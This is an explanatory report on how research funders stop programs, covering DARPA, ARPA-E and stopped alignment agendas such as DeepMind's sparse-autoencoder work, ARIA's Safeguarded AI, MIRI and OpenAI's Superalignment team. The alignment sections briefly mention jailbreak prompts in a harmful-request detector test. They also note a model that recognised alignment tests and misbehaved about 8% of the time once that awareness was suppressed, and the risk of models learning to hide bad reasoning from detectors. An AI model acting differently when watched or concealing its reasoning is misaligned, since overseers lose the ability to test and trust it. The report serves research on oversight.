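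Even the stated reasons warrant some caution. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write their history of Strategic Computing, but a new office director, Howard Frank, then decided to cancel the contract. According to Roland, Frank thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one. Frank changed his mind twice more, and Roland ended the project early when the promised money was not confirmed in writing. The quality of the research was not a factor. Roland and Shiman also never got all the records DARPA had promised, although Roland doubts anyone was trying to hide much.

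No one seems to have good figures on why programs were ended across DARPA as a whole. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies documented more than 120 technologies that reached users, but did not try to document all the failures. Outside the 18 programs it followed from 1991, it did not claim to have statistically valid data on why technologies fail to reach users.

The table gives the reason that the people in charge stated, where there is one, and otherwise the best-supported explanation.

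| Program | Exam set in advance | Result | Who ended it | Reason | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | 1,000 words with less than 10% semantic error within five years | Harpy reached 1,011 words and 5%, but experts disputed the test | DARPA, 1976 | Tight budget, no clear military customer, disputed result | Companies continued, and DARPA returned in 1984 with agreed tests |
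| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Demonstrations on roads, around obstacles and across open country | Reached about 20 km/h on roads and 3 km/h on rough ground | DARPA, late 1980s | Still far from military use, with a tight budget | Carnegie Mellon and later DARPA programs continued the research |
| SPEAKeasy | Performance in a military exercise | Better than expected | DARPA, 1996 | New director wanted to leave the field | A joint military radio program used its technology |
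| Arsenal Ship | A ship with about 500 missiles and a crew of 50 or fewer, within a price limit | Designs only | The Navy, 1997 | Lack of money | The Navy put cruise missiles on converted submarines |
| Total Information Awareness | None that affected the decision | Unfinished | Congress, 2003 | Privacy | Intelligence agencies continued some of the research |
| XS-1 | Ten flights in ten days | Engine passed a ten-day ground test, but no vehicle flew | Boeing, 2020 | Boeing moved its money to other programs | DARPA ended the program without a spaceplane |
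| DRACO | Flight of a nuclear engine by 2027 | No flight | DARPA and NASA, 2025 | Cheaper launches and new studies | No flight followed |
| Liberty Lifter | A full-size seaplane | Designs, simulations and tank tests | DARPA, 2025 | DARPA said the design work had shown feasibility | DARPA did not build the aircraft |

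## Evidence on whether early stopping improves research

The eight programs help explain why DARPA stops work, but they do not show whether stopping early improves its research. To find out, someone would have to compare similar projects that a funder did and did not end early, and count what the saved money paid for. Nobody seems to have done this at DARPA, which has kept its internal records from almost all outside researchers. The available evidence comes from ARPA-E, a study of one year's new DARPA programs, and research on how people behave when a project is failing or when they might lose their funding.

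### ARPA-E's red projects

ARPA-E did open its records, and Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed them as consultants to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The average award was $2.3 million, and teams negotiated their milestones with the program director.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that program directors rate every project each quarter. Green means the project is meeting its milestones, yellow means it has missed some but can recover, and red means it has missed a significant go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Directors gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The next table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

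| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red that kept its funding had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating three months later. If each rating depended only on the one before, about three quarters of these projects would be rated yellow or green after a year.

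About 39% of ARPA-E projects had at least one red quarter, meaning they had missed a go/no-go milestone, but the agency ended only 25 of 440 projects early (6%). That is roughly one termination for every seven projects with a red quarter. The National Academies describe all 440 projects as completed, but elsewhere count only 234 as completed by the end of 2015. If the 25 terminations came from those 234, the share is 11%, or about one for every four projects with a red quarter. On either count, most projects that missed a go/no-go milestone continued.

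Directors can have good reasons for this. If a lead researcher falls ill for six months, a rule that ends any project after two red quarters would stop the work for a reason unrelated to the technology. Directors can also revise a missed milestone instead of ending the project. ARPA-E added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects. The share of projects with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record edits to existing milestones.

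These changes make the recoveries hard to interpret. A battery team's rating might go from red to yellow because the team fixed its battery, or because the director agreed to accept a worse one. We also can't infer from the recoveries how the 25 terminated projects would have done, since directors presumably kept the red projects they thought they could save.

Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E expanded both budgets and timelines more often than it cut them. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. Across 440 projects, the added money comes to $88 million. If the 25 terminated projects were of average size and ended halfway through, stopping them saved about $29 million, or 3% of roughly $1 billion in awards. On these rough figures, extending projects affected ARPA-E's spending more than ending them did.

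### What happened to the projects ARPA-E cut

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, treat an award as a set of options that let the director abandon, shrink or expand the project later. They found that directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. This makes sense for a funder that selects very risky projects, because it limits the losses on the bad ones.

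Of the 25 terminated projects, 22 had a red rating at the end. Missed milestones therefore seem to have mattered much more in these terminations than in the eight DARPA programs. ARPA-E's projects were small, and the agency could end one without giving up on a whole field or negotiating with the Navy.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. If ARPA-E cuts a three-year project to two years, that project should be compared with one that always had two years, because otherwise its shorter length alone could explain why it produced less.

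The most likely explanation is that directors cut the weaker projects. But the cuts themselves could also have made the results worse. A team that planned to publish in its third year may have published little after two, even if its idea was good, while a team with a two-year plan would have arranged its work to finish in that time.

Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their data are good evidence that directors notice poor performance and respond by putting less money at risk. But the study had no comparison group of similar projects that ARPA-E had left alone, so it can't show that intervening produced better technology. To create such a group, ARPA-E would have to keep funding some failing projects chosen at random, which would be hard to justify to Congress.

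The longer-term results of ARPA-E's funding don't show whether early stopping improves research. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes a later study by Goldstein and other researchers, which followed 25 startups that received ARPA-E awards in 2010. These startups obtained significantly more patents than the comparison groups. As businesses, they did better than startups whose applications ARPA-E had rejected, but no better than clean-energy startups that had never applied or startups funded by another Energy Department office that takes fewer risks. ARPA-E selected, funded and actively managed these startups, so the study can't isolate the effect of its willingness to stop projects.

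David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, thinks the agency should be judged by its few enormous successes. One of them, the battery company QuantumScape, grew out of ARPA-E research at Stanford and was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion, about as much as ARPA-E had spent on all its projects since it began. A company's market value is a poor measure of public benefit, but with returns this uneven, wrongly ending one project could lose more value than the agency saves by ending hundreds of bad ones. A study of 25 terminations could easily miss a loss that rare.

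### One year of new DARPA programs

The best data on DARPA itself come from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, which traced 18 programs from fiscal year 1991. The researchers tried to include every program DARPA started that year, which avoided the usual bias toward famous successes. They deliberately left out only a counter-drug program that they considered atypical of the agency. By 2001, 12 of the 18 programs (67%) had transitioned. The researchers had expected about 25%, roughly the rate at which industrial projects at a similar stage of development succeed in the market.

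Nine of the 18 programs had an unusually good chance of a transition. Five were "insertion" programs, designed to get a technology into military equipment faster, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of these nine transitioned. Of the other nine programs, five did, or 56%. With so few programs, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%.

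The institute also defined success broadly. It counted a technology once a military service had adopted it in a major system, even if that system was still under development. It included work that other organizations had started or contributed to, as long as DARPA's role was substantial. DARPA paid for the study, and the DARPA manager of the contract contributed ideas and information. The institute says its conclusions are its own, and it criticized the agency's record-keeping and high turnover. Still, an independent team with a stricter definition might have found a much lower success rate.

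The six programs that had not transitioned are more useful for thinking about early stopping, although one was still in research and might yet succeed. Three of the six had no clear objective, no transition plan and little interest from the military services. The institute thought these weaknesses pointed toward failure from the beginning, so an early review might have caught them. But to know how reliable these warning signs are, one would also have to count the successful programs that began with them.

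Two other cases would have been harder to judge early. DARPA and its industrial partners spent about six years on a fuel cell for underwater drones before they gave up on it. Another program made synthetic diamond for cooling electronics and cut the price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The technology worked, so the program would have passed every review of its technical milestones, but the military services decided that overheating wasn't a serious enough problem to justify redesigning their existing equipment.

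The institute says that knowing when to stop is "exceedingly hard for DARPA". It also reports that many of DARPA's military customers thought it stopped too early, before a technology was ready for them to use. Those customers would prefer DARPA to pay for the extra years of development, so their complaint isn't strong evidence that it should have continued. But the complaint is some reason to doubt that DARPA's usual mistake is continuing for too long.

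### Auditors look for a success rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to assess DARPA's more recent transitions. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The auditors could not calculate a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and tracked transitions inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have been little help in judging early stopping, because the 150 programs did not include any that DARPA ended early.

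The auditors then examined a random sample of ten programs. The most important factors in a successful transition were military or commercial demand for the technology and a connection to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program started. If that is true of programs in general, a director could identify some likely failures before any research began.

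GAO recommended that DARPA assess each program's plan for transition at regular milestone reviews. The Department of Defense would not order DARPA to do more than it was already doing, and in June 2018 DARPA confirmed that it planned no further action. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

A funder can raise its transition rate by starting with technology that is nearly finished. Elsewhere in the Defense Department, GAO found an average rate of more than 70% in a group of programs meant to help technologies reach military users. Most of those programs work with fairly mature technology. In the Rapid Innovation Program, which also funds technology for military use, GAO found that 22 of 44 completed projects had transitioned. DARPA could raise its own rate by ending its riskiest programs, even if the country ended up with worse technology.

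The lack of records on abandoned work hampers research on innovation in general. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, point out that most studies begin with patents or published papers, which are the ideas that somebody decided were worth finishing. To study how people decide to give up, they used proposals for internet standards instead. DARPA could make a similar study possible by recording, for each terminated team, the missed target, the reason for stopping and what competitors later achieved.

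### Escalation of commitment

The psychological case for stopping rules begins with "escalation of commitment", the tendency to put more money into a failing choice because one has already committed to it. Barry Staw demonstrated this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked business students to choose which of a company's two divisions should receive research money, then told them how the division had performed and asked them to allocate more. Other students were told that someone else had made the first choice. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

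Continuing a troubled project doesn't always involve this mistake. Suppose a project has spent $50 million of its $60 million budget and would pay $200 million if it succeeded. If its chance of success has fallen to 10%, finishing is still worth $20 million on average and costs only another $10 million. The mistake is to count the $50 million already spent as a reason to continue.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested ways to get managers to withdraw failing products. Managers in their experiments decided whether to launch a new product and later, after poor results, whether to withdraw it. Many kept the product going when they should have stopped. Better information did not solve the problem, because managers tended to interpret it as supporting their original decision. Having managers commit to a stopping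 rule in advance reduced this persistence, as did giving the later decision to a new person.

The two remedies resemble the exams in the Heilmeier questions and DARPA's rotation of program managers. The experiment is better evidence for them than the recollections of former managers, because the researchers compared people who faced the same bad results with and without each remedy. But the managers in the experiment worked with a product's sales and profits, which make it fairly easy to define failure in advance. A program manager has much less evidence for deciding whether a half-working prototype has failed. The program manager may also know the people who would lose their jobs if the program ended, a concern that participants in a simulated product launch don't have.

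ARPA-E's records allow a rough check on whether new managers stop more projects. About 70% of its projects changed program director at least once. If new directors were much more willing to stop failing work, those projects should have ended early more often. The National Academies found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination, after controlling for organization type, award size and planned project length. Projects that changed director were also no more likely to finish with a green or a red rating.

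This test is weak because it includes only 25 terminations. A project that ARPA-E ended in its first year also had less time to get a new director, which could hide a real effect. But the result gives some reason to doubt that rotation alone makes an agency stop more of its failing projects. A new director may hesitate to cancel a project after a few weeks in the job, and the team will probably have an explanation ready for whatever went wrong under the previous director. In the experiment, however, the new person only had to decide whether to stop.

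### What the threat of termination does

Stopping rules can affect which projects researchers choose, even before any project is stopped. A researcher who will lose funding after a bad first year has a reason to avoid projects that might start badly. The economist Gustavo Manso analyzed this problem in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). According to the National Academies' summary, he argued that short-term rewards and strict termination rules can work well for improving a known technology, but that people looking for something new need tolerance for failure and more time.

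A simplified version of Manso's model has two stages. In each stage, the researcher can use an ordinary method, which succeeds half the time, or try a new one. The new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every time it is used. Otherwise it always fails.

| Plan | Expected successes, stage one | Expected successes, stage two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary method twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
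| Try the new method and drop it if it fails | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Use the new method twice, whatever happens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the second plan, the researcher continues with the new method 40% of the time and returns to the ordinary one 60% of the time, so the expected number of successes in stage two is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This plan is best for the funder.

Now suppose the funder dismisses anyone who fails in stage one. The researcher has a 50% chance of keeping the job with the ordinary method and 40% with the new one. A researcher who cares mainly about keeping the job will choose the ordinary method, and nobody will find out whether the new one works. Manso's solution is for the funder to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

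Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could follow a previous manager's strategy or experiment with the location, recipe and price. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from all 20 rounds, and some a share of the profits from only the last ten, so early losses did not reduce their pay. The last group explored more than the others and were more likely to discover a better strategy.

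In another version of the game, participants could be dismissed halfway through if their early profits were too low. This threat made them less innovative, but the effect was smaller when they were promised a payment on dismissal. The experiment isolates the effect of the threat better than any study of real laboratories could. But failed exploration did less harm in the game than it usually does, because a bad round at the lemonade stand lost very little money and the next one started immediately.

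Evidence from working scientists supports the same conclusion. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, supports people rather than projects and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually funds projects with aims set in advance. A 2011 study by Azoulay, Manso and Joshua Graff Zivin, cited by Azoulay and colleagues, found that Hughes investigators published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with NIH grants.

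The institute tries to pick exceptional scientists, so part of the difference may come from qualities that its selectors noticed and the researchers couldn't measure. Hughes investigators also had both more freedom and more time, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Nor does it test go/no-go milestones, since the main threat to an NIH grantee is that the next application will fail. Hughes investigators have to pass reviews too, although these come years apart and the reviewers are more forgiving of early failure. The study is good evidence for giving excellent scientists time and freedom, but much weaker evidence against stopping a $3 million engineering project that has missed its target.

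### Dropping an idea without punishing the researcher

The experiments on escalation and Manso's model are compatible, though they seem to support opposite policies. In the model, the worst plan is to continue with the new method after it has failed. The researcher should drop the idea, but the funder should keep supporting the researcher. DARPA and ARPA-E often can't drop an idea without also dropping the researcher, because the team loses its funding when the project ends.

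Azoulay and colleagues suggest one way around this. They argue that program managers at agencies like DARPA do most of the exploring, by choosing the goals and picking several risky approaches. The agencies tolerate failure by these managers, even if they do not tolerate it by the teams the managers fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) likewise describes a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure at DARPA.

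This division of labor works best when the manager knows which approaches to try and the teams mainly have to carry them out. If four teams are testing four battery chemistries, the manager has already taken the risk of including an unusual one, and the team working on it can't switch to a safer chemistry to protect its funding. But if the funder is paying a team to find an approach nobody has thought of, the team has to do the exploring, and the threat of termination is more likely to push it toward something predictable.

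The value of stopping early also depends on how informative an early failure is. In the simplified model, one failure proves that the new method is useless. Suppose instead that 60% of new methods are sound, but only one in ten of the sound ones works in the first stage, because the equipment is still crude. After a failure, the chance that the method is sound is 0.54 / 0.94, or about 57%. If sound methods always work in the second stage, this is better than the ordinary method's 50%, so the researcher should continue with the new method. A strict reviewer might have judged the early systems that led to Harpy to be failures of this kind. A stopping rule is much easier to defend when the test measures something the idea requires, such as whether a battery material can store enough energy.

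The case for stopping is even stronger when the next phase is expensive and the possible payoff is moderate, as in the earlier expected-value example. The Hughes result is more relevant to open-ended research by a few good scientists, which is usually cheap to continue and hard to test early.

A funder can also reduce the harm done by the threat of early termination. In the lemonade experiment, the payment on dismissal preserved some of the participants' willingness to explore. The equivalent for a research team would be money to finish its experiments, write up what went wrong and keep its students employed while they look for other work. If an agency ends a three-year, $3 million project after the first year, $2 million remains. Six more months at the same rate would cost $500,000, leaving $1.5 million for other projects.

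## Alignment research agendas that were stopped or redirected

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. It includes studying how to train such systems and how to find out what a trained system is doing.

Alignment researchers rarely face reviews like DARPA's, but they have given up or cut back several agendas since 2020. Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders is the best documented case because the team published its test, its scores and its reasons.

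### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of a few thousand numbers, called activations. The model has to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a list, so a single number usually responds to many unrelated things, and a researcher can read every number and still not know what the model is representing.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

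*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the activation and *b* is a constant. Each *d* is a dictionary item, called a latent, and each *f* is that latent's strength in the activation. Some of DeepMind's dictionaries had about 131,000 latents, nearly all of them at zero for any given text. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalizing the number of latents in use.

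Researchers don't specify what the autoencoder's latents should mean, but they hope the latents will match concepts people recognize. The activation for a sentence about a Paris bakery might then be 0.8 of "France" plus 0.5 of "bread".

If sparse autoencoders could break any activation into the concepts a model uses, it would be easier to solve many other problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. It also had no list of the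 model's true concepts to compare the latents with.

### The test and the simpler method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals like detecting deception, it should already make something new possible. They picked a task that other people cared about and where they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage.

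The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labeled examples. A probe on sparse autoencoder latents works the same way but uses only one latent or a few dozen.

The team predicted that the latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of these.

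To test the prediction, the team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tried them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The second set used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request.

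Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
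| One latent | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse, though the best one sometimes came close |

Contrary to the prediction, the latents lost more accuracy on new prompts than the linear probe did. The drop of 0.048 also suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the model had about harmful intent. The team wondered whether its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so it trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap.

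The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. Early in the project, one of the latents that best separated the two training sets did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before training the final probes. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on new prompts.

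Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail this test. Or the concepts may be there but current autoencoders learn them badly, which better training could fix. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which would justify different decisions.

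### From a bad score to a decision

The team's standard for success was loose. Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would beat the simpler method, but coming close while working in a different way would also count in its favor. A supporter could argue that it passed, since a handful of latents came fairly close to a nearly perfect score and helped find errors in the data. Any dispute would have been over imprecise wording, as it was when the builders and critics of the speech system Harpy disagreed about its test.

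Smith and colleagues write that the result was "disheartening but not enough to pivot" by itself. Other groups had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behavior. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had found linear probes better at detecting deceptive behavior. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, had found sparse autoencoders slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

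*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the broadest comparison, which tested probes on many datasets. Sparse autoencoders rarely performed best, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. They seemed good at finding flaws in datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline, which discouraged them because they wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed. Two of the study's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were on DeepMind's team, so it was not fully independent evidence, but it covered far more tasks than DeepMind's own test.

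The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. It kept them as a tool and turned to other projects, including comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It said it might return to that research if someone made progress on the method's main problems or found an especially promising direction.

Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data made from features they had chosen, because nobody knows the true concepts in a real model. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a structure that is easier to learn, but this experiment tested the original hope more directly than the harmful-prompt task did.

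### Practical tasks or full understanding

In December 2025, the DeepMind team extended its conclusion to interpretability research in general. Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains it at greater length and gives up complete reverse-engineering as the team's main aim. It says researchers should instead choose a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal, and try the simplest methods first. Those exploring out of curiosity should set a time limit, then look for a task that can confirm their findings. The team aims for two weeks but says the best limit will vary.

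Google DeepMind now thinks its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders would have gone much faster with practical tests. The team learned little from six months of improving reconstruction scores, but the practical tests gave it a reason to change direction.

Its main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had computed that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

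In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. Software engineers can look for a bug by printing messages as a program runs, but a debugger shows them what it is doing at each step. Gao thinks fully understanding a network would be a similar improvement over testing its behavior, especially if the model is hiding its intentions. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who understand a method have a better chance of noticing when its assumptions no longer hold.

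Gao agrees that research needs feedback but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Researchers can replace the parts of a model with their explanations of those parts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behavior and check whether the behavior remains. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behavior. Gao's group has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

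That is a large improvement, but Gao's group trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still far from being able to explain the most powerful models.

One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain about one behavior would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for partial explanations. Another reader was more worried about the pragmatic approach, because a model that developers train until a detector stops finding bad thoughts may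 learn to hide them. Researchers who understood the model more deeply might be harder to fool.

Others object to the proxy tasks themselves. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone limited themselves to plans that would be useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that simpler methods avoid, so researchers who judge both by the same practical scores will keep whatever scores well and lose the work that produces understanding.

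Google DeepMind accepts part of this. It can't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time, and it warns that a proxy task can mislead. For instance, a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now" would pass an easy test but miss strategic lies. The team also thinks a good task can measure understanding. In one such exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to find it.

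DeepMind has the better argument about sparse autoencoders. Supporters of the method expected it to make many other tasks easier, so its repeated failures to do so count against it. The argument is weaker against Gao's whole program, because he doesn't promise that small, fully understood models will help with today's tasks. But he admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests. He doesn't say what score techniques should reach, or by when, which would make it hard to tell a slow success from a failure.

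### Safeguarded AI

Unlike DeepMind's team, the Safeguarded AI program has a funder, a director and a planned end much like those of a DARPA program. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government modeled on DARPA. The program has a budget of £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to make AI systems prove they were safe before anyone relied on them. If an AI system controlled part of an electricity grid, for example, engineers, with help from AI, would first write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the risk of a blackout. Another AI system would search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a simple, trustworthy program would check the proof. If the safety check failed during operation, a backup controller could take over. Dalrymple called this arrangement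 a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, divided the work into three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding** would build the language for the models and the software for checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would adapt leading AI models to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers.
- **Applications** would use the results on real problems, such as power grids or clinical trials.

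For its final test, the program had to show an AI tool that was both better and more robust than current practice in at least one narrow field, in a use that would be worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it. Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought this required the technology to be achievable in less than 15 years and to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He didn't say when ARIA would check these numbers or what it would do if they looked wrong.

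ARIA released the money in phases. In machine learning, it first paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered an £18 million grant, about 30% of the program's budget, to one organization that would do all the work in this area. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

ARIA canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably fund nobody. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized he could, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

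The decision shows how fast an agency like this can act when a few people have the authority. It also came before the large payment, when stopping was cheap. But Dalrymple was relying on a forecast. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This supports the forecast for programming, but proving that an AI controller will keep a power grid stable is a different kind of problem, and general models could still be poor at it.

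In 2026, ARIA also canceled the second phase of the applications work, to which it had planned to advance two to four groups. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page on the program, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which matters because a gatekeeper can do little about a dangerous model that anyone can run without one.

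This is close to how a kill criterion would work, since ARIA named an assumption, found it was false and dropped the work that depended on it. But the agency described the assumption this way only when it announced the change. It also doesn't say which model or event proved the assumption wrong, so outsiders can't check whether ARIA should have acted a year earlier.

In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million to the software tools and added, as another reason for the new direction, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to help AI agents produce software and other systems, along with mathematical proofs that these work correctly. ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, on subjects including containing AI agents and protecting code in Android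 devices.

DARPA's HACMS program, which ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to lead, provides some evidence that this could work. In the program, software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. The proofs took a great deal of human work, which AI might now reduce.

The new goals are sensible but easier to meet. Ammann defines success during the program as "credible proof points" and a set of tools that makes them possible. Verified security software could meet that standard without showing that anyone can safely control a very powerful AI system. If the program succeeds in 2027, it will not have met the test Dalrymple set in 2024.

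### MIRI's research after 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organizations to work on alignment. In 2017 it began largely private research into new ways to build AI that people could understand and direct more easily than systems that learn by gradually adjusting millions of numbers.

MIRI reported steady progress on a research project in 2019 but was disappointed by the concrete results. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

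MIRI had not said publicly what result or date would end the project, and outsiders couldn't evaluate research they hadn't seen. Soares was unusually frank for the head of an organization that depends on donations, but he didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly. Other groups could learn little from the failure about what to avoid.

Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started new experiments. MIRI also continued its separate, more public research on agent theory. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee later said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing against building superhuman AI. MIRI says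 it is willing to drop even the beliefs and strategies it is best known for if they prove mistaken.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use many copies of it.

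In December 2023, the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. A small model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples, often incorrectly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than the small model but below GPT-4's full ability.

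Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team ten months into a four-year effort with a deadline of July 2027. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. No research result prompted the decision. Some members moved to other groups at OpenAI, while Leike went to Anthropic to lead research on many of the same problems. Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

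### Failed tests, expert judgment and organizational change

Sorting the cases by what prompted each decision leaves only one that depended much on a test.

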